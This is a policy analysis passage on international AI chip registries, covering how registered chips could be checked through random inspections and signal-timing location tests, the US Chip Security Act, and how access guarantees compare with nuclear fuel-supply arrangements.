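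Unregistered chips could still support large training runs even as their share of the world's supply shrinks. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is already only about 1.5 percent of that supply, but it is enough for 22 clusters of 30,000 H100s, each large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Belfield notes that AI chips go out of date within a few years, so the unregistered stock should matter less over time. However, old chips will remain useful for as long as they work, especially as algorithms improve.

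"Ghost chips" are new chips that never enter the registry, named after ghost guns, which are privately made firearms without serial numbers. Ghost chips could come from a secret factory or from undeclared production at a known one. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today because they would have to be large and complex. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, roughly the level needed for efficient AI training, and a new plant would need lithography machines that other governments can track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists satellites and human sources as ways to find unregistered plants. It expresses less confidence in tracking raw materials, because many may not be specific to AI.

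Undeclared production at a known factory is more plausible. Sastry and colleagues still think it unlikely, and suggest putting counters on the manufacturing equipment and looking for unexplained purchases of materials. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would add random inspections of production lines. All of these checks require the factory's government to let inspectors in. TSMC's customers and allies could press it to agree, but they have little influence over SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's AI chips. It is well known that SMIC makes these chips, but nobody outside China could register them individually without China's cooperation.

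### Cost and states that stay out

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that a registry of individual chips would have to be largely automated, because factories make millions of AI chips a year. The cost per chip could still be small compared with a price of $30,000 or more. Inspectors and investigators would probably cost more than the database. OHGOOD suggests a refundable deposit of about 5 percent of a chip's price, paid back over five years to owners who keep their entries accurate. On a $30,000 chip, that is $1,500, returned at $300 a year. A company with 100,000 new chips would have $150 million tied up at the start, giving it equally good reasons to keep accurate records and to oppose the plan.

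Some states will decline to report. A registry can still record what its members ship to those states, as Behrens and colleagues propose, but it could not track the chips after delivery. Scher and colleagues would go further and have members refuse by default to sell AI chips to outsiders. That would give states a reason to join, but the rule could also resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which critics have long called unfair to states without nuclear weapons. If China stayed out, the registry would not cover the chips that Huawei makes there. Those chips are a small part of the world's supply, but China is the country whose AI development the members most want to observe.

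Other governments may be willing to join but lack the staff to inspect data centers or check companies' reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that they may need international funding or technical help. Without it, smugglers could route chips through the countries least able to detect them.

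## How a registry could be checked

Each registry entry relies on a report, which may be false or out of date. Governments can check the entry by sending inspectors to look for the chip, or by having a trusted computer send the chip a signal and time the reply. Both methods help show where a chip is, but finding out what it is computing requires other methods, which are much less developed.

### Random inspection

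Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose that a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, and that inspectors pick n entries at random and look for each chip. A single check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − f, so all n checks do with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of discovering at least one missing chip is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

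| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When few chips are missing, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by f, the fraction missing. The size of the registry hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 20,000. Small thefts take many checks to find, as the 0.25 percent row shows for a manager who sells 50 chips out of 20,000. Inspectors with a complete list can find a large diversion with far fewer. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, as Nvidia's first audit suggested, seven random checks would have had a better than 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

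The formula works only if the checks are independent. If a country has 100 data centers of equal size and one has sold all its chips, an inspector who checks 300 chips at a single randomly chosen site has a 1 percent chance of detecting the missing chips. Spreading the same 300 checks at random across the country raises the chance to 95 percent, but the travel costs far more.

Each check must also be reliable. If inspectors mistake a dummy for a real chip half the time, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. The Super Micro case suggests that reading a chip's identity electronically is safer than reading a sticker. Chips may also be missing for legitimate reasons. If 0.5 percent of chips are away for repair at any time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of including at least one of them, so inspectors need a way to confirm innocent explanations before anyone faces a penalty.

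Announcing visits lowers the share of chips that appear missing, f, on the day of the inspection. Suppose that 1 percent of chips are missing but that operators, given notice, can cover up nine absences in ten. The apparent missing share then falls to 0.1 percent, and the inspectors' 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding an absence. If operators can cover up every absence, no number of checks will help. Inspectors can regain some of the lost chance of detection by announcing only the site and choosing the servers after they arrive.

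### Timing a signal

A timed signal lets a government check a chip without visiting it. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

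maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore tests a chip registered in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a signal could travel only 600 kilometers each way in that time, so the chip must be within that distance. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, which would put the chip within 400 kilometers, but a cautious inspector would use the larger figure.

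Belfield puts the delays at a few microseconds, which is far too short for this purpose. Light travels only about a kilometer in that time, and a round trip between New York and London takes it at least 37 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply can have causes other than distance. If the chip in Johor took 30 milliseconds to answer, it might be in Hong Kong, or the network might be busy. Every millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature also adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance. A good system would therefore place landmarks close to data centers, repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

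Tim Fist, a former engineer, said the method would locate chips to the level of a country, according to TechSpot. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but hardly enough to tell the Malaysian state of Johor from Singapore, even though moving a chip between them can require a US license. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply from a chip in under a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China.

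Location also doesn't show who owns or uses a chip. Timing checks would reveal chips shipped to China, but chips that stay in Malaysia would pass even if a Beijing company secretly owned them or rented all of them.

Some chips will not respond, because they are broken, switched off, on an isolated network or held by smugglers. Inspectors can concentrate their visits on these chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, of which 980,000 respond in time, and 10,000 of the unresponsive ones are missing. Then 1 percent of all registered chips are missing, but half of the unresponsive ones are. Five random visits to unresponsive chips would be slightly more likely to reveal at least one missing chip than 300 random visits across the whole registry.

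### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia makes the largest known use of location checks. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who has designed chips, said that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology. TechSpot reported that independent experts had told Reuters he was right.

That December, Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software for data center owners. It sends an outside service information such as how heavily the chips are used and whether parts are failing. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that the software could also show which country a chip was in, without using GPS. People familiar with a prototype said that it combined the timing of replies to Nvidia's servers with knowledge of the network's geography, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.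 Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London noted that Nvidia's announcement did not specify whether the location came from the customer, the network or some other source, according to Vietnam Star. A location entered by the customer would be self-reported, so it would not provide an independent check.

Nvidia now offers such a service, called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's technical description, it uses "attestation", in which a chip proves cryptographically that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Attestation works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin series. The service monitors older Hopper chips without attestation, so the evidence is weaker for the H100 and for the H200, the chip the United States licenses for China.

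Nvidia later began requiring some cloud providers to use the software. In early November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia will also send people to check sites.

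Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all of them were Blackwell Ultras, they would make up less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. The program should grow quickly now that it is compulsory for neoclouds, which include the kind of company most often suspected of diversion. But Nvidia is checking its own customers, and it has already miscounted Megaspeed's purchases. An international registry would be better off if someone other than the seller ran the landmarks or at least saw the raw results. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems to accept part of this. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), submitted to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to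 work together.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a condition of exporting AI chips. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 with Foster and six other cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government described a voice vote that day.

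The act was not yet law as of December 9, 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defense bill included it, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the defense bill in June. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several "chip security mechanisms" and vary them by region and company:

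- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips under its control
- timed signals from a trusted landmark, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination

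An American cloud company could therefore vouch for its own data center in Malaysia, while Commerce might demand timed signals from a Malaysian competitor. The next table lists the June text's deadlines, which the final bill may have changed.

| Time after enactment | Step | If enacted in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
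| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Commerce issues a final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Commerce completes a study of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to 4 years | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

The bill has become less demanding over time. The first version gave Commerce 180 days to require location checks. The text the committee passed in March 2026 gave it a year, but required its final rule to make companies report when they could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. In June, the bill provided only that the rule "may include" such a requirement. Commerce could also waive any part of the act that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, subject to certain findings and 30 days' notice to Congress.

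*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The sampling arithmetic supports the second objection, because an owner who can predict a visit can reduce the share of missing chips to almost nothing before inspectors arrive. Commerce could require surprise visits in its regulations, since "periodic" does not rule them out.

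The act would also allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a national compute registry for chips abroad. Rehman wants this to be mandatory because the records could later help verify a treaty. Even a mandatory record would be far from complete, because the June text exempts chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and appears to leave out chips already abroad until someone transfers them again.

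The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Less than three weeks later, it made its own location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so "infeasible" is now hard to defend, at least for newer chips. The industry's concerns about cost and security are better founded.

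### Back doors

A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. In the summer of 2025, during a dispute over Nvidia's H20, China's cyber regulator met with the company about what it called "serious security issues" with its chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that the chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

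When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it wrote that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It said the software only reads data and cannot disable a chip, and it promised to publish the code for the part that customers install.

A chip can report its location by signing a number and sending it back, without having a function that lets someone shut it down remotely. But any software that reports to an outside service gives attackers one more target, and a company that can update the software could later add functions to it. Published code lets customers check what runs on their own machines, but not the chip's internal design or Nvidia's servers, so a Chinese buyer still has to trust Nvidia on much of this.

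To reassure buyers, Huizenga's June text provides that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a block on operating outside a set area, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. This is narrower than a ban because it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged and does not restrict what chipmakers do voluntarily.

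For an international registry, trust in the landmark servers would matter as much as the chips' security. China is unlikely to accept a system in which an American company runs all the servers that check its chips. Several governments could each run landmarks, send their own signals, and check one another's results. They would still have to agree on who makes and protects the secret keys, because anyone who copied a chip's key could impersonate that chip.

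### What is the chip computing?

A data center can pass every location check while training a model that an agreement forbids. The United States already has a milder version of this problem when it enforces the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would depend on knowing what chips are doing. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. Larger groups would have to be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

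Chips training a large model exchange much more data than chips running separate copies of a finished one, so network traffic is one clue to whether chips are being used for training. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does in ordinary use. An inspector who measured only network traffic or electricity could easily confuse reinforcement learning with ordinary use.

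Shavit's 2023 proposal would give inspectors stronger evidence. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts of a run to confirm that the record was genuine and matched the fingerprints. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips for a secret run and each of those chips held a fingerprint from it, the same sampling formula shows that inspecting about 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the run. The developer would have to let inspectors test its records against its data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

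Other proposals would prevent forbidden computing instead of detecting it afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists hardware that stops after a set number of operations, chips that need a renewable license to keep working, and chips that can connect only to a fixed group of others. It says that some of its mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

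All these features must withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who can open the server and study it for years. Existing security features, such as Nvidia's attestation, mainly address the easier problem of protecting a customer's data from hackers or from the company that runs the data center. They can show that a chip is running approved software, but not whether that software is training a frontier model. Tamper-evident seals and enclosures may be more practical in the near term than hardware that nobody can alter, since they only have to reveal interference to the next inspector.

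For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first and rely on tamper-resistant features only once they exist. Congress has moved in the other direction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) appears to delete workload verification from the subjects that Commerce would have to study, and the June 2026 text does not mention it. Removing it made the bill easier for industry to accept, but the act would now do little to prepare for an agreement on how countries use their chips.

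### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors decide in advance how large a loss they need to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. A chip registry would need a similar threshold. In a country with a million registered H100s, inspectors would need 99 random checks to detect the loss of 30,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. They would need almost 4,000 checks to detect the loss of 758, the November rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies.

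Iraq showed the limits of checking only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while the country pursued a secret weapons program. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Random checks of chips listed in a registry would likewise miss any chip that nobody registered. Inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites, and evidence such as electricity use and factory records to decide where to go.

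The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands one is publicly accusing another, may reveal how it got its information, and risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. Selecting sites at random avoids these problems, since a visit then implies no suspicion. The convention's routine inspections of chemical plants have been far more common. During a challenge inspection, the rules let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, and data center operators would probably ask for similar protection.

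Chips are harder to inspect than nuclear or chemical materials in one respect, because moving them leaves no lasting trace. Inspectors can find traces of uranium or nerve agents long after someone has moved them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can take up to 108 hours after a challenge inspection team arrives in the country to let it into the site, though inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. A data center's operator could remove many chips before the inspectors reached the site. Chip inspections would need much shorter notice, or timed signals that kept running between visits.

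## What an access guarantee would promise

States that let inspectors into their data centers would expect computing power in return. Registry proposals usually call this "access", which can mean permission to buy chips, a place in the queue for them, time on someone else's computers, or money to pay for any of these. A government would need to know which of these it was getting before accepting inspections.

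### The parts of a guarantee

The value of an access guarantee depends on who promises what to whom, on what conditions and for how long. It also depends on who decides whether someone has broken the promise, and what the remedy is. The remedy could be money, replacement computing time from another supplier, or release from the duty to accept inspections. If a government promises 1,000 H200s "subject to national security" and is the only judge of national security, the buyer has little more assurance than it had without the promise.

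A dependable guarantee needs commitments from both the supplier and the supplier's government, as two events in 2026 show. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A customer's contract with Anthropic could not have kept them running, since a contract between companies does not bind a government. In November, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that Nvidia was not letting them ship servers already on order. A US government promise to grant licenses would not have helped those customers, because the obstacle was a company. The buyer's own government can also block access, as Beijing did when it kept most licensed H200s out of mainland China.

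The promised quantity needs a unit. Suppose a treaty signed in 2026 promises a country the use of 1,000 H200s. If the treaty names that model, the country will still have H200s in 2031. If it promises the same total processing performance, 15,830,000, the supplier can meet it today with 264 Blackwell Ultra chips and later with fewer, newer chips. Either way, the country falls behind, because the compute used to train notable models has roughly quadrupled every year. At that rate, an amount that covers 1 percent of a leading training run now would cover about 0.001 percent in five years. A fixed share of each year's chip production would keep up better, but suppliers would be committing themselves to quantities that nobody can forecast.

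### Not cutting off, supplying and subsidizing

A government that promises not to cut off supply agrees not to block a sale or service that a buyer and seller have arranged. A promise to supply goes further, because someone must deliver even when chips are scarce and other customers would pay more. A donor can subsidize the price without promising anything about supply.

A university in Nairobi that wants 1,000 H200s would need $30 million at $30,000 each. If the United States promises not to cut off supply, the university can rely on getting past export controls, but it still has to find a seller and the money. If Nvidia promises to supply the chips, the university has a delivery date but still needs the $30 million. A grant would cover the price, but the university still couldn't get the chips if BIS started requiring a license and refused it, or if Nvidia had sold out. The university can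 count on getting the chips only if it has both promises and the grant.

A promise not to cut off supply matters most for rented chips and finished models, which a supplier can switch off in minutes. Buyers who already own their chips need it mainly for repairs and software updates.

### Four forms

The table compares four forms a guarantee could take, based on the kinds of access described earlier: owning chips, hosting them, renting them abroad and using finished models.

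| Form | Kind of promise | Access it provides | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| License-free quota | Not to cut off supply, up to a limit | Owning, and hosting on a small scale | Buyers without money or electricity, and anyone who needs more than the quota |
| Purchase right for compliant states | Not to cut off supply, or to supply if it includes a place in the queue | Owning and hosting | States that fail or refuse the checks, and states that can't afford chips |
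| Shared international data center | To supply computing time | Renting abroad | Users who do not win time or cannot send their data abroad |
| Fund that buys cloud time | Subsidy | Renting abroad and using finished models | Users whom cloud companies or their governments turn away |

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted small orders from licensing, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. This quota had no fixed duration, no outside judge and no remedy, and buyers lost it when BIS dropped the rule. A regulation that one agency can withdraw doesn't provide a fixed term or an independent judge, but a treaty could provide both.

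Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the best-known version of a purchase right. It would let only compliant states import advanced chips in bulk, and an International AI Agency would help check compliance. If a state failed, members would reassess it once it complied. The agreement would remove a barrier for compliant states, but it would not oblige anyone to sell to them. To promise supply, members would have to add something like a reserved share of production.

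The condition could exclude states that are willing to comply but unable to. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reported that 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. A country without a strategy is unlikely to have a regulator that can supervise data centers to an international standard. The harm would be limited because Belfield's rule covers only large quantities. A hospital in a non-compliant state could still buy a few servers, though a company there could not build a large national cloud.

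Europe already has a shared facility in EuroHPC, the program behind the EU supercomputers mentioned earlier. Nagar and Eaves explain that companies as well as researchers can use its machines, provided they publish their results. That condition is reasonable for publicly funded machines, but it excludes start-ups that need to keep their work secret. Users also have to apply, so they can compete for time but aren't guaranteed it.

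Suppose 100 countries equally share a center with 10,000 H100s. Each could use 100 chips all year or the whole center for less than four days a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, either option provides about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, around 1 percent of a training run of 10^26. Together, the members could complete a run of that size in under ten months. A shared center is therefore much better suited to training one joint model than a hundred national ones. It also creates a new dependence on the host country, which can close the center.

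A fund that buys cloud time is the easiest form of guarantee to set up, because it doesn't need its own building or chips. At $2 an hour, $10 million pays for about 570 H100s for a year. If a shortage doubles the price, the same money pays for 285, so the fund can't promise users a fixed amount of computing power. Contributors can also give cloud time directly. The main US program for researchers, which has 26 corporate and nonprofit partners, depends partly on cloud credits that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate.

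### What the nuclear treaties promise

Proposals for access guarantees often take the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their model. The treaty recognizes five states with nuclear weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The article also bars all members from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards.

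Article III of the nuclear treaty requires safeguards on the material in question. It does not make each export depend on whether the whole country has been found compliant with safeguards, as Belfield's summary suggests. A chip agreement that judged whole states would therefore start from a stricter rule than the treaty did. The main nuclear suppliers adopted a stricter rule in 1992, when they agreed to export only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but in 2008 they exempted India, a large and friendly country.

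The treaty's benefits are in Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as they respect the ban on weapons. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must cooperate in developing peaceful uses further, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article does not specify quantities, prices or delivery dates, or which country must supply which. A state that cannot buy a reactor therefore has a political complaint, but would struggle to show that any particular supplier had broken the treaty.

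The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a dual mandate. Article II of its statute requires it to try to spread the benefits of atomic energy faster and more widely, and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. Belfield would give the International AI Agency the same two tasks for AI, and the benefits would include help with skills and computing infrastructure.

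The International Atomic Energy Agency pays for most inspections from its members' compulsory dues, but its main fund for technical assistance depends on voluntary contributions, which came to around 90 million euros a year in the early 2020s. An AI agency funded in the same way could count on money for inspections but not for helping its members.

Supply promises between individual states have sometimes failed. In 1963, the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress changed the conditions by barring nuclear exports to countries like India unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused and American deliveries ended. The station avoided a shutdown only because France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s.

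Joint ownership did not protect Iran either. In the 1970s, Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with its plant in France. After Iran's 1979 revolution, Iran and France had a long dispute over money and deliveries, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited the episode to argue that their country needs its own enrichment plants. Countries that part-own a data center abroad would run a similar risk.

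### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The fuel bank is a more exact promise than Article IV. The IAEA's board approved it in 2010 as a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material used in ordinary reactor fuel. Donors gave about $150 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, contributed $50 million with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, and the United States gave nearly as much. Most of the rest came from the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Kazakhstan hosts the bank at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country. In 2019, thirteen years after the nonprofit's first offer, the plant received 90 tonnes of uranium, about enough for the first full load of one large reactor.

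A member can buy from the bank only if it meets three conditions:

- A disruption has interrupted the supply of fuel to a power plant, and the member cannot get a replacement on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of declared nuclear material in the country, and its board is not considering any problem with safeguards there.
- The country has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards.

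The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to restock. The agency's director general applies the conditions, so the governments on its board do not have to vote on each request. Members also keep the right to enrich uranium themselves, which mattered to developing countries that suspected the bank was meant to discourage them from doing so.

The fuel bank has nearly every part that Article IV lacks. The IAEA owns the uranium, so it doesn't have to persuade a supplier to deliver it, and the conditions specify who qualifies and who decides. The promise is also very limited, with no discount, no help for a country that has never had a supply to lose, and no more fuel than the bank holds.

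No member drew on the bank in its first years, because the commercial market kept working. The bank may have been unnecessary, or it may have given suppliers less reason to cut off customers who could turn to it.

In 2011, the IAEA's board approved a British scheme to reassure foreign customers of uranium enrichment companies in Britain. The British government promises in advance not to block deliveries to a customer as long as it keeps meeting its non-proliferation obligations. This is cheaper than a guarantee backed by a stockpile. The United States could make a similar promise about chips by issuing licenses that it could withdraw only for listed reasons.

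### Where chips differ from uranium

AI chips lose their value in years, while low-enriched uranium keeps for decades. A reserve of 10,000 H100s, bought in 2023 for about $300 million, would now have the same total processing performance as about 2,640 Blackwell Ultra chips. Belfield argues that because chips are hard to stockpile, members could put pressure on a state by withholding new ones. But rapid aging also makes a guarantee expensive, because the guarantor has to keep buying new chips.

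A compute reserve would therefore have to consist of chips in use. Cloud companies could agree to provide a certain number of their chips to a member whose supply had failed, and rent those chips out on interruptible terms until then. A member could start using the chips over a network within hours, faster than it could get fuel from the fuel bank, whose uranium has to be transported and made into fuel. The reserve would need that speed because a company that loses its cloud service stops work the same day, while a reactor runs for one to two years between refuelings, which gives its operator time to find another supplier.

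The uranium and chip industries also differ commercially. Governments own or part-own the largest uranium enrichment companies, including those of Russia, France and China, and can commit them to a foreign policy. Nvidia belongs to private shareholders. The US government can refuse it an export license but ordinarily can't make it supply Kenya before Microsoft, so a promise to supply chips would need Nvidia's agreement, a contract with a cloud company or a new law. India could also replace American uranium with French, whereas a country cut off from Nvidia would have to use chips that are slower, scarcer or equally subject to US law.

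It is also unclear how much computing power would be enough, because a country can always use more. A guarantee therefore has to specify an amount, which its members will probably keep trying to renegotiate. For uranium, by contrast, engineers can calculate how much a reactor needs, and a buyer gains little from having ten times as much.

### Proposals and money since 2024

Recent registry proposals are much more specific about what members must report than about what they would receive. The consortium that Behrens and colleagues propose would study how computing power is distributed and whether shortages hold back poorer regions, but it would not promise anyone more of it. They mention that a later organization might manage access, mainly to keep large amounts of compute away from malicious or careless users. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would encourage countries to join by offering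 access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members could use it to run existing models but not to train frontier ones.

France has emphasized sharing more. In 2024, according to Belfield, its national AI commission called for a 500 million euro international fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. How much the mechanism would provide depends on what the 1 percent applies to. One percent of the world's AI computing power would be about 440,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 times what the main US research program provides. One percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $100 million.

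The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a fund, Current AI, but did not adopt the 1 percent mechanism. The fund started with $400 million in commitments from governments, foundations and companies, with a goal of reaching $2.5 billion over five years. It works mainly on open data and software. About 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, which called for making AI more accessible, but the United States did not.

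The most detailed financing plan is in a July 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General. The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and proposes a Global Fund for AI for those at the bottom, where private investors see too little return. With $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years, the fund would help a group of these countries acquire basic skills, data, models and computing power. For the poorest, the report recommends cloud services and a small amount of local hardware. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the steering committee, and independent experts would assess the investments. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

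A $3 billion fund that spent a third of its money on computing could rent about 14,000 H100s for four years at $2 an hour each. Split equally, that would give each of the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable about 155 chips. This is plenty for adapting existing models and training researchers, but it would not bring any of them near the frontier. The whole $3 billion is less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average month of that third quarter.

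All contributions would be voluntary. The United Nations report suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion of those transactions. The report also describes bonds modeled on those of Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds that the pledges will repay, so the money is available at once. This would make a fund more like a guarantee, because a new government would still be legally bound to pay.

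Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN News (2026) reported. In July, he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centers for a separate UN network on AI skills. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists the delivery of the financing report as the completed milestone.

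| Promise | Sum | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, 2021–2027 | About €7 billion | Supercomputers in use, mainly for Europe |
| Current AI, Paris, 2025 | $400 million committed, $2.5 billion sought | A working organization, mostly for data and software |
| African AI fund, 2025 | $60 billion | A resolution to create it |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion proposed | A target, with recommendations still due in July 2026 |
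| "1% AI" mechanism | No fixed sum | A proposal |

Of these, only EuroHPC has clearly turned its money into large-scale computing power. The UN report warned that several of the funds announced around that time had no clear source of money. By its count, even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

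Access to chips would depend on permission as well as money, and the US government, which has the most control over them, is wary of international bodies. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That position would be hard to reconcile with letting an outside body decide whether the US had broken a promise on chips.

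### China's offer

China has created its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China ratified the agreement in November and counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

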